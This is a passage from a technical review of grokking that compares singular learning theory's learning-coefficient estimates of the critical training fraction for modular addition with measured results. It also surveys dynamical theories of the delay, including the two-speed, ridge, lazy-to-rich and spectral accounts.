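This rough calculation is the author's own, not a published result. When the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training set, the one with the smaller λ is preferred, ignoring constants. In the 2023 counts for modular addition, 2λ for the memorising solution is the number of stored examples, fp². For the generalising solution it is at least 4p, and Panickssery and Vaintrob measured about 8p. Using the measured value, the two solutions have equal λ at f = 8/p, so the boundary should be there, or at f = 4/p with the smaller count.

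| p | Boundary with 2λ = 4p | Boundary with 2λ = 8p | Measured by Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.075 | 0.151 | about 0.39 |
| 113 | 0.035 | 0.071 | about 0.39 |
| 251 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.39 to 0.42 |
| 397 | 0.010 | 0.020 | about 0.42 |

The last column shows the shared crossing because Bi and colleagues don't give a separate boundary for each prime. The estimate falls by a factor of 7.5 from the smallest prime to the largest, while the measured boundary hardly changes and may rise slightly. The two would agree at p = 397 only if 2λ for the generalising solution were about 63,000, or 20 times the 8p line.

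The constants that the estimate leaves out probably can't make up the difference. At f = 0.4 and p = 397, the training set has 63,000 answers. If a learner treats the answers as arbitrary, storing each one adds log p units of free energy, or about 377,000 in total, whatever the network's internal design. The 8p directions of the generalising solution contribute about 17,500. The constants would have to add about 360,000 units to the generalising solution alone.

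The estimate also has a flaw at the low end, because with 4p random questions about one number in 55 never appears in first position. A network that learns separate weights for each number in each position cannot learn the first-position weights for those numbers. Seeing every number takes about p log p random questions, so the boundary should fall no faster than log p / p. This correction is small compared with the gap.

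### Training time

Bi and colleagues trained every network for 40,000 steps, each on 512 examples. At f = 0.4, that is about 18,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 and only 325 for p = 397. The free-energy comparison assumes unlimited training time, so a network that is still memorising when training stops may appear to be on the wrong side of the boundary.

Longer training lowers the boundary. For p = 113, Nanda and colleagues found that one-layer transformers with full-batch training grokked at training fractions between 30% and 50%, and generalised immediately at 60% or more. At 10% and 20% they had not grokked after 40,000 epochs, which puts the boundary between 20% and 30%.

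In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained 200 networks with p = 113 on still smaller fractions of the table, 12% to 16% (1,500 to 2,050 examples). Many runs stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of epochs, and some then generalised perfectly. They chose these sizes to be somewhat above their estimate of the critical dataset size, so that estimate is below 12%. The 8p line gives 7%. For this modulus, then, enough training closes most of the sixfold gap between the λ estimate and the boundary of Bi and colleagues, and a factor of less than two may remain.

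*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measured the waiting time before grokking in 297 runs that grokked, with training fractions f from 0.3 to 0.97. The time was roughly proportional to f^(−2.04). If this relation holds, the smallest fraction that groks within a fixed number of steps would fall roughly as the inverse square root of that number, and lowering it from 0.40 to 0.07 would take about 35 times as many steps.

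That figure is almost certainly too low. Kataria's fit leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised after 150,000 steps, many of which were probably the slowest. Power and colleagues found that, for a table of permutations, each percentage point removed from the training share lengthened the time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 40% to 7% would multiply the time by a factor between 66,000 and 650,000. Both figures are extrapolations far outside the measured range, but with either one, a sweep of 40,000 steps would be too short to reach the λ boundary.

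Time limits could also explain why the apparent boundary stays level. A larger p makes the generalising solution relatively simpler, which should lower the boundary, but it also allows time for fewer passes through the data, which should raise it. The two effects may roughly cancel between p = 53 and p = 397. The growing variance between seeds, which Bi and colleagues take as evidence of a transition, could partly come from networks that were still partway through grokking when training stopped.

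### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a multiple of the squared weights to the average loss. In a Bayesian reading, this term is multiplied by n, like the loss, whereas λ is multiplied only by log n. Weight decay can therefore matter much more than λ if one solution needs larger weights than the other, and the rough estimate ignores this.

In the theory of Varma and colleagues, a solution is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. A memorising network needs larger weights as it stores more examples, while the size of a generalising network's weights doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so at some dataset size the two are equally efficient. This has the same form as the λ argument, with squared weights in place of λ.

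Their theory predicts that the strength of weight decay should not move the boundary, as long as there is some. To test this without the long wait, they trained networks on the whole table until the networks generalised, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. The critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

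In Bi and colleagues' map for p = 113, however, the boundary of the grokking region does shift with weight decay. Stronger weight decay speeds up grokking, so a boundary set by the time limit would shift this way. This shift is the best sign in their data that the boundary near 0.4 isn't the point where the two solutions are equally good.

### Network size

Bi and colleagues kept their transformer the same size while the table grew 56-fold, so the network became smaller relative to the table as p increased. This too would keep the boundary high, because larger networks seem to generalise from less data. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that the critical dataset size falls as the hidden layers get wider.

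The network may even have been too small to memorise its training data at the largest primes. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and found that they could store about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, the roughly 500,000 weights of the network at p = 397 hold about 390,000 bits, while 40% of the table takes 545,000. The two transformers differ in design, so this comparison is only indicative. If it is right, the network at that size had no complete memorising solution to compete with the generalising one. Bi and colleagues warn that capacity could become the bottleneck well beyond their range of primes, but it may already have been the bottleneck within that range.

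Song and Ye's results also show that grokking depends on learning speed. They compared how long a network takes to memorise random labels with how long it takes to learn modular division from half of the table. Small networks learned division sooner than they could have memorised the labels, and generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise. Grokking began at roughly the network size where the two times were equal. Song and Ye fitted formulas for both times to primes p up to 139, and predicted that beyond p ≈ 168 no network size would grok consistently. At p = 197 and p = 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked in all ten seeds.

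### Derivations of the boundary

Nobody seems to have derived the critical training fraction from SLT. Cullen and colleagues' λ formulas don't contain the training fraction, so the critical value can't be derived from them. Lakkapragada's modular-addition networks, all with p = 53 and f = 0.4, were almost exactly on Bi and colleagues' boundary, which may partly explain why only a third of them grokked.

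The existing derivations start from other theories, and both predict that the boundary falls as p grows. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, studied which features the gradient pushes each hidden neuron towards in a two-layer network. With the full table, these features are single-frequency waves. Tian proved that on the order of p log p random examples are enough to keep them stable, so the required fraction of the table shrinks like log p / p. In experiments with 2,048 hidden neurons, the boundary followed this curve. Near the boundary, the outcome also depends on the learning rate. With p = 127 and 20% of the table, networks generalised at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005.

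Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, offer a possible reason why the boundary doesn't move as p grows. Early in training, while the weights are still close to their starting values, a network behaves like a simpler method called kernel regression. They proved that such a method cannot get a low squared error on modular addition unless it sees at least a constant fraction of the table, however large p is. Once the network has moved away from its starting weights, about p^(5/3) examples are enough, a fraction that falls like p^(−1/3) and would roughly halve the boundary from p = 53 to p = 397. Networks whose training ends in the early stage would need a constant fraction, which fits the level boundary, although nobody has checked whether those of Bi and colleagues were still in that stage.

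Gromov also found that the critical fraction falls as p grows, though he warned that it is hard to measure precisely because runs close to it take so long. Repeating the ungrokking experiment of Varma and colleagues at several primes would avoid most of that wait. If the critical fraction fell roughly in proportion to 1/p, allowing for the logarithm, that would be good evidence for the λ estimate, whereas a fraction that stayed constant even in this experiment would be strong evidence against it.

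## Predicting the delay from the equations of training

The theories that predict how long grokking takes start from the equations of gradient training, which give how fast each weight changes at every moment. These equations are too hard to solve in full for modular addition, so most of the work uses simpler models. In the most complete example, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how long a model with one true feature and many noise features takes to generalise.

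### One weak feature among many noise features

Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. The first input is εy, so it always reveals the label, but the signal strength ε is small, for example 0.01. The other d inputs are random numbers of ordinary size that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

f = uv · εy + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

where z₁ to z_d are the noise inputs and u, v and the w's are the weights. Training minimises half the average squared difference between f and y over n examples. Write θ for εuv, the model's use of the true feature. The ideal solution has θ = 1 and all noise weights at zero.

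With 360 noise features and 400 samples, the noise weights can account for about 90% of the variation in the training labels by chance. This fit is useless on new examples, but by Gning and Dohmatob's formula it is enough to get 99.9% of the training labels right.

The noise weights start moving at full speed, because the gradient on each one depends on how its input happens to correlate with the labels. The gradient on u is proportional to εv and the gradient on v to εu, so if u and v start out equal, θ grows at the rate

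dθ/dt = 2ε × (remaining error) × θ.

The growth is slow because ε is small, and slower still while θ itself is small. The noise weights also hold it back, since they remove most of the error that would otherwise push θ up. Once they have settled, the remaining error is about (1 − d/n)(1 − θ), and the equation becomes

dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n) θ(1 − θ).

This is logistic growth, the S-shaped curve of a population filling its habitat. The time it takes to get from a starting value θ₀ to a target δ is

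T = log[δ(1 − θ₀) / (θ₀(1 − δ))] / (2ε(1 − d/n)).

With ε = 0.01, d = 360, n = 400, a start of 0.01 and a target of 0.5, the delay is log 99 / (2 × 0.01 × 0.1), which is about 2,300 time units. Time is the number of steps times the learning rate, so at the learning rate of 0.5 that Gning and Dohmatob used for gradient descent, the delay is about 4,600 steps. Halving the signal doubles the delay, which agrees with their general result that the delay is inversely proportional to ε.

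At θ = 0.5 the model has not yet generalised, as its test accuracy is only about 63%. Test accuracy depends on the ratio of θ to the length of the noise weight vector, and reaching 95% requires θ ≈ 0.83. The table gives both delays, calculated from their formulas with one setting changed at a time.

| Change | Time to θ = 0.5 | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2,298 | 3,096 |
| signal 0.005 | 4,595 | 6,191 |
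| start at θ = 0.001 | 3,453 | 4,252 |
| 200 noise features | 460 | 509 |
| weight decay 0.0001 | 2,618 | 3,881 |
| weight decay 0.0002 | 3,050 | never |

### Predicted times and actual runs

Gning and Dohmatob drew random training sets, solved the full equations numerically and ran ordinary gradient descent. With 360 noise features and 400 samples, the measured times to 95% accuracy were close to the predicted ones. The times rose linearly with log(1/θ₀), as the formula requires, and gradient descent gave nearly the same curves as the continuous equations. These results test the approximations rather than the theory's relevance to real networks, because the runs follow the equations that the formula simplifies.

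Two of the approximations are rougher than the plots suggest. The factor 1 − d/n is an average over training sets. The variance that Gning and Dohmatob derive gives a standard deviation of about 21% of that average for 360 noise features and 400 samples. The predicted delay is therefore off by a similar amount unless the experimenter computes the factor for the actual training set, which is possible before training starts. In another of their experiments, with 8,000 noise features and 10,000 samples, the standard deviation is only 3%. Some combinations of the noise weights also settle slowly. According to the standard law for random matrices, the slowest take about 380 time units in the smaller experiment, which is well below the delay but not instantaneous.

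Grokking fails when weight decay is too strong. With weight decay of strength μ, θ levels off at 1 − μ/(ε(1 − d/n)) instead of 1, which explains the last row of the table. In the experiments with ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 prevented grokking, as predicted, while at ε = 0.1 the model grokked at every strength shown.

It also fails if there are more noise features than samples. The noise weights can then fit every label exactly, so no error remains to push θ up, and test accuracy stays near chance.

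Just short of that point, the model can learn the feature well before it generalises. With 395 noise features and 400 samples, the noise weights are so large that θ = 0.9 gives a test accuracy of only about 84%. Gning and Dohmatob prove that the extra wait for generalisation grows without limit, relative to the time it takes to learn the feature, as the number of noise features approaches the number of samples. Their prediction for a single run is least reliable here, because the same variance formula gives a spread of 63% between training sets of this size.

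### What the free energy contains in this model

Gning and Dohmatob mention SLT only as background, and they point out that a plateau in training error is different from late generalisation. They do not calculate a learning coefficient. The calculation that follows is this report's own.

The loss depends on u and v only through θ, and it is a quadratic function of the d + 1 numbers θ, w₁, …, w_d. If there are more samples than noise features, it rises in every one of these directions around the ideal solution. The model has d + 2 weights. The remaining direction increases u and decreases v so that uv stays the same, and along it the loss is flat. So

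λ = (d + 1)/2,

or 180.5 for 360 noise features. The signal strength doesn't appear, because ε only rescales one of the directions, and rescaling leaves λ unchanged.

The loss gap doesn't depend on ε either. When the noise weights have settled and θ is still close to zero, the training loss is about (1 − d/n)/2 = 0.05. It is zero at the ideal solution. With 400 samples, the gap contributes 20 units of free energy.

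The memorising state is a saddle, not a minimum, so strictly it has no learning coefficient. If we freeze u and v at zero, the noise weights alone give λ = d/2 = 180. The true feature then adds ½ log 400, or about 3 units, to the free energy, so the ideal solution has a net advantage of 17 units. Lowering the signal from 0.01 to 0.001 does not change this advantage but lengthens the delay from 2,300 to 23,000. The two leading terms of the free energy therefore cannot determine the delay. They give the direction of the transition and, on their own, a critical sample size of about 366 for any signal strength.

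The signal does enter the constant term, through the prior. To bring θ to 1, u and v must both reach 1/√ε, which is 10 for ε = 0.01, and a standard normal prior then adds ½(u² + v²) = 100 units of free energy. With this prior, a Bayesian learner would ignore the true feature at 400 samples. The weight decay formula gives the same result, because the prior corresponds to a weight decay of 1/n = 0.0025, far above the level that stops grokking. But runs without weight decay have no counterpart to the prior, and their delay is still proportional to 1/ε.

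### Ridge regression

In the two-speed model, generalisation happens late because something must first grow, but the delay can also come from something that must first disappear. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved this for ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) in *To Grok Grokking*. They claim the first proof that covers all three stages of grokking: early fitting, a long period of poor generalisation, and eventual generalisation.

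The model has more weights than samples. Gradient descent quickly adjusts the combinations of weights that affect predictions on the training examples. Only weight decay changes the other combinations, whose random starting values cause errors on new examples. Each step shrinks them by a factor of 1 − ημ, where η is the learning rate and μ is the weight decay coefficient, so the delay before the model generalizes is proportional to 1/(ημ).

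For their default experiment (100 samples, 1,000 weights, η = 1, μ = 0.0001), the bounds imply that fitting ends by about step 1,500 and generalisation starts no earlier than about step 12,000. Solving for the shrinkage directly puts the start of generalisation at about step 23,000, so the lower bound is right to within a factor of two. The measured times followed the bounds as Xu and colleagues varied weight decay, sample size and the scale of the starting weights. The dependence was qualitatively similar in a two-layer network with both layers trained.

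However, the test of generalisation in this experiment is very easy. Xu and colleagues count the model as generalising when its squared error on new data falls to 0.01, but with their settings a model that always outputs zero already has an error of 0.001. Training therefore only has to remove the effect of the starting weights. The theorem itself covers harder cases, provided there are enough samples.

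The case for a free-energy explanation is even weaker in this model. Every set of weights that fits the training data perfectly has the same training loss and the same λ, equal to half the number of samples, whether or not it generalises. Only the prior can distinguish them, and weight decay plays the role of the prior in training.

### A distribution of delays

Runs with identical settings can grok at very different times because their training sets and starting weights differ. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) calculated the distribution of these times for two solvable classifiers.

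In the simpler one, each input is a single number. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, and the gap between them is empty (this ε is half the width of the gap, not a signal strength). The classifier has one weight b, the threshold between the classes. Gradient descent moves b exponentially towards x̄, the average of the training inputs. Training error reaches zero when b passes the training example closest to the gap, and test error reaches zero when b enters the gap. Without regularisation, the delay between the two is

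t = log[(ε + s − x̄) / (ε − x̄)],

where s is the distance from the edge of the gap to that closest example. With ε = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the delay is 1.9 time units if x̄ = 0.05 and 3.4 if x̄ = 0.09. If x̄ lies outside the gap, the classifier never generalises perfectly. With two training examples per class, by their formula, it does so for 64% of training sets at ε = 0.4 and 8% at ε = 0.04.

Žunkovič and Ilievski's second model separates two balls of points in many dimensions, and its delays fall into two groups. Some runs generalise while the useful weight is growing, after a time that depends on the starting weights. The rest generalise only after the useless weights decay, and all have the same delay, which grows as the gap between the balls narrows. Žunkovič and Ilievski do not expect the predicted curves to match real experiments in detail, because the curves come from a rough limit of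 many samples, but they expect the two groups to appear more widely. Xu and colleagues note that the derivations are not rigorous proofs.

### From lazy to rich training

The best-known dynamical account of grokking in neural networks is that training shifts from lazy to rich. In lazy training, the weights barely move from their starting values, as in the early stage that Cullen and colleagues modelled, so the network uses fixed, random features. In rich training, the features change. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a grokking network first fits the data lazily, with its initial features, and learns better ones only later.

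Their main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of one combination of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs about D² samples to learn this, but one that adapts its features needs only about D. With a dataset between the two sizes, the network can therefore memorise the training data early and generalise much later. They controlled the laziness by multiplying the network's output by a factor α. A larger α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, lowering α also almost eliminated the delay on modular addition.

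Kumar and colleagues also trained a small network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weights grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that grokking is always a switch to a solution with smaller weights. They attributed the earlier link between grokking and large starting weights to large weights making training lazier. But they gave no formula for when the transition should happen or how much data it needs.

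*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) later showed that, with weight decay, training quickly approaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one. According to Xu and colleagues, this analysis does not prove that the first solution generalises badly or that the second generalises well. They tried to prove the complete lazy-to-rich account and could not. It is easy to show that each neuron stays near its starting point, but many tiny movements might still add up to a good solution early on.

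*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) objects that the account does not explain why some networks find the right structure quickly while others do so only after a delay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) keeps the two regimes but replaces the sudden switch between them with slow feature learning that continues throughout training.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to giving a timing formula for modular addition. Weight decay keeps the network from fitting the training targets exactly. The fraction of the target left unfitted in a particular direction is 2μ/(Λ + 2μ), where Λ measures how readily the output changes in that direction. When Λ equals 18μ, for example, a tenth of the target is left unfitted. This remaining error keeps changing the features, which increases Λ in the wave-like directions that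 addition needs, while weight decay reduces it. Once Λ is large enough, the network answers unseen questions correctly, and the time this takes is proportional to 1/(ημ).

Pracher and colleagues tested the prediction on an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and the times to generalise followed the predicted scaling where weight decay was weak. A one-block transformer followed it too, although it doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. The formula gives only the scaling, not the number of steps, because it follows one wave at a time and needs values for how strongly the error acts on the features and for the Λ at which generalisation begins. It also gives an infinite delay at zero weight decay, so it cannot cover the runs of Gromov or Kumar and colleagues. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling is weak evidence for feature learning, since ridge regression, whose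 features never change, has the same scaling.

Exact proofs for modular addition have so far covered only part of a training run. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026; this is Akash Kumar, not the Tanishq Kumar of the lazy-to-rich paper) proves that a wide network can answer every training question correctly, with a nearly flat loss, while its accuracy on unseen questions goes from zero to one. One of its theorems holds for every prime from 101 upwards and nearly half the addition table. But the network has to start from weights constructed for the proof, and the paper does not prove that a randomly initialised network ever reaches such a state. In experiments with p = 31, all 20 randomly initialised networks passed 90% held-out accuracy between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window fixed before the runs.

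### The case for SLT

Defenders of SLT can reply that these models are much easier than the networks the theory is meant for. Gning and Dohmatob give their model the true feature as an input, and say the next step is to study models that have to discover it. A network that learns modular addition must build its waves from arbitrary symbols. Nobody can solve the equations of training for large networks, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives this as the reason for using SLT. The paper treats training as an idealised Bayesian process, derives predictions from that, and tests them in real networks.

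This method succeeded in the mouse-and-cheese experiment of Elliott and colleagues, where they predicted the order of the agent's strategies, though not the timing, without equations for its training. None of the delay formulas above predicts such an order for a network whose solutions are not known in advance.

A recent theorem does put λ into a formula for time. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, considered noisy training with two separate sets of perfect solutions and a single pass between them. At a low noise level T, the average time to get from one set to the other is approximately

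C · T^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/T)^(m − 1) · e^(h/T),

where d is now the total number of weights, λ and m belong to the starting set, h is the height of the pass and C is a constant that they calculate. As in the diffusion model of Hennick and De Baerdemacker, a smaller λ means a longer stay, which would help to explain why a network that has generalised rarely goes back to memorising.

But λ is a correction to the height of the pass, and the theory of the posterior does not give that height. At T = 0.01, raising the pass by 0.05 multiplies the time by about 150. The theorem also requires a barrier and noise that is equally strong in all directions. Wang and Zhu say that applying it to grokking would first require finding the separate regions and checking the passage between them. The two-speed model has no such barrier, because the loss falls throughout the slow growth of θ, and gradient descent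 completes that growth without noise.
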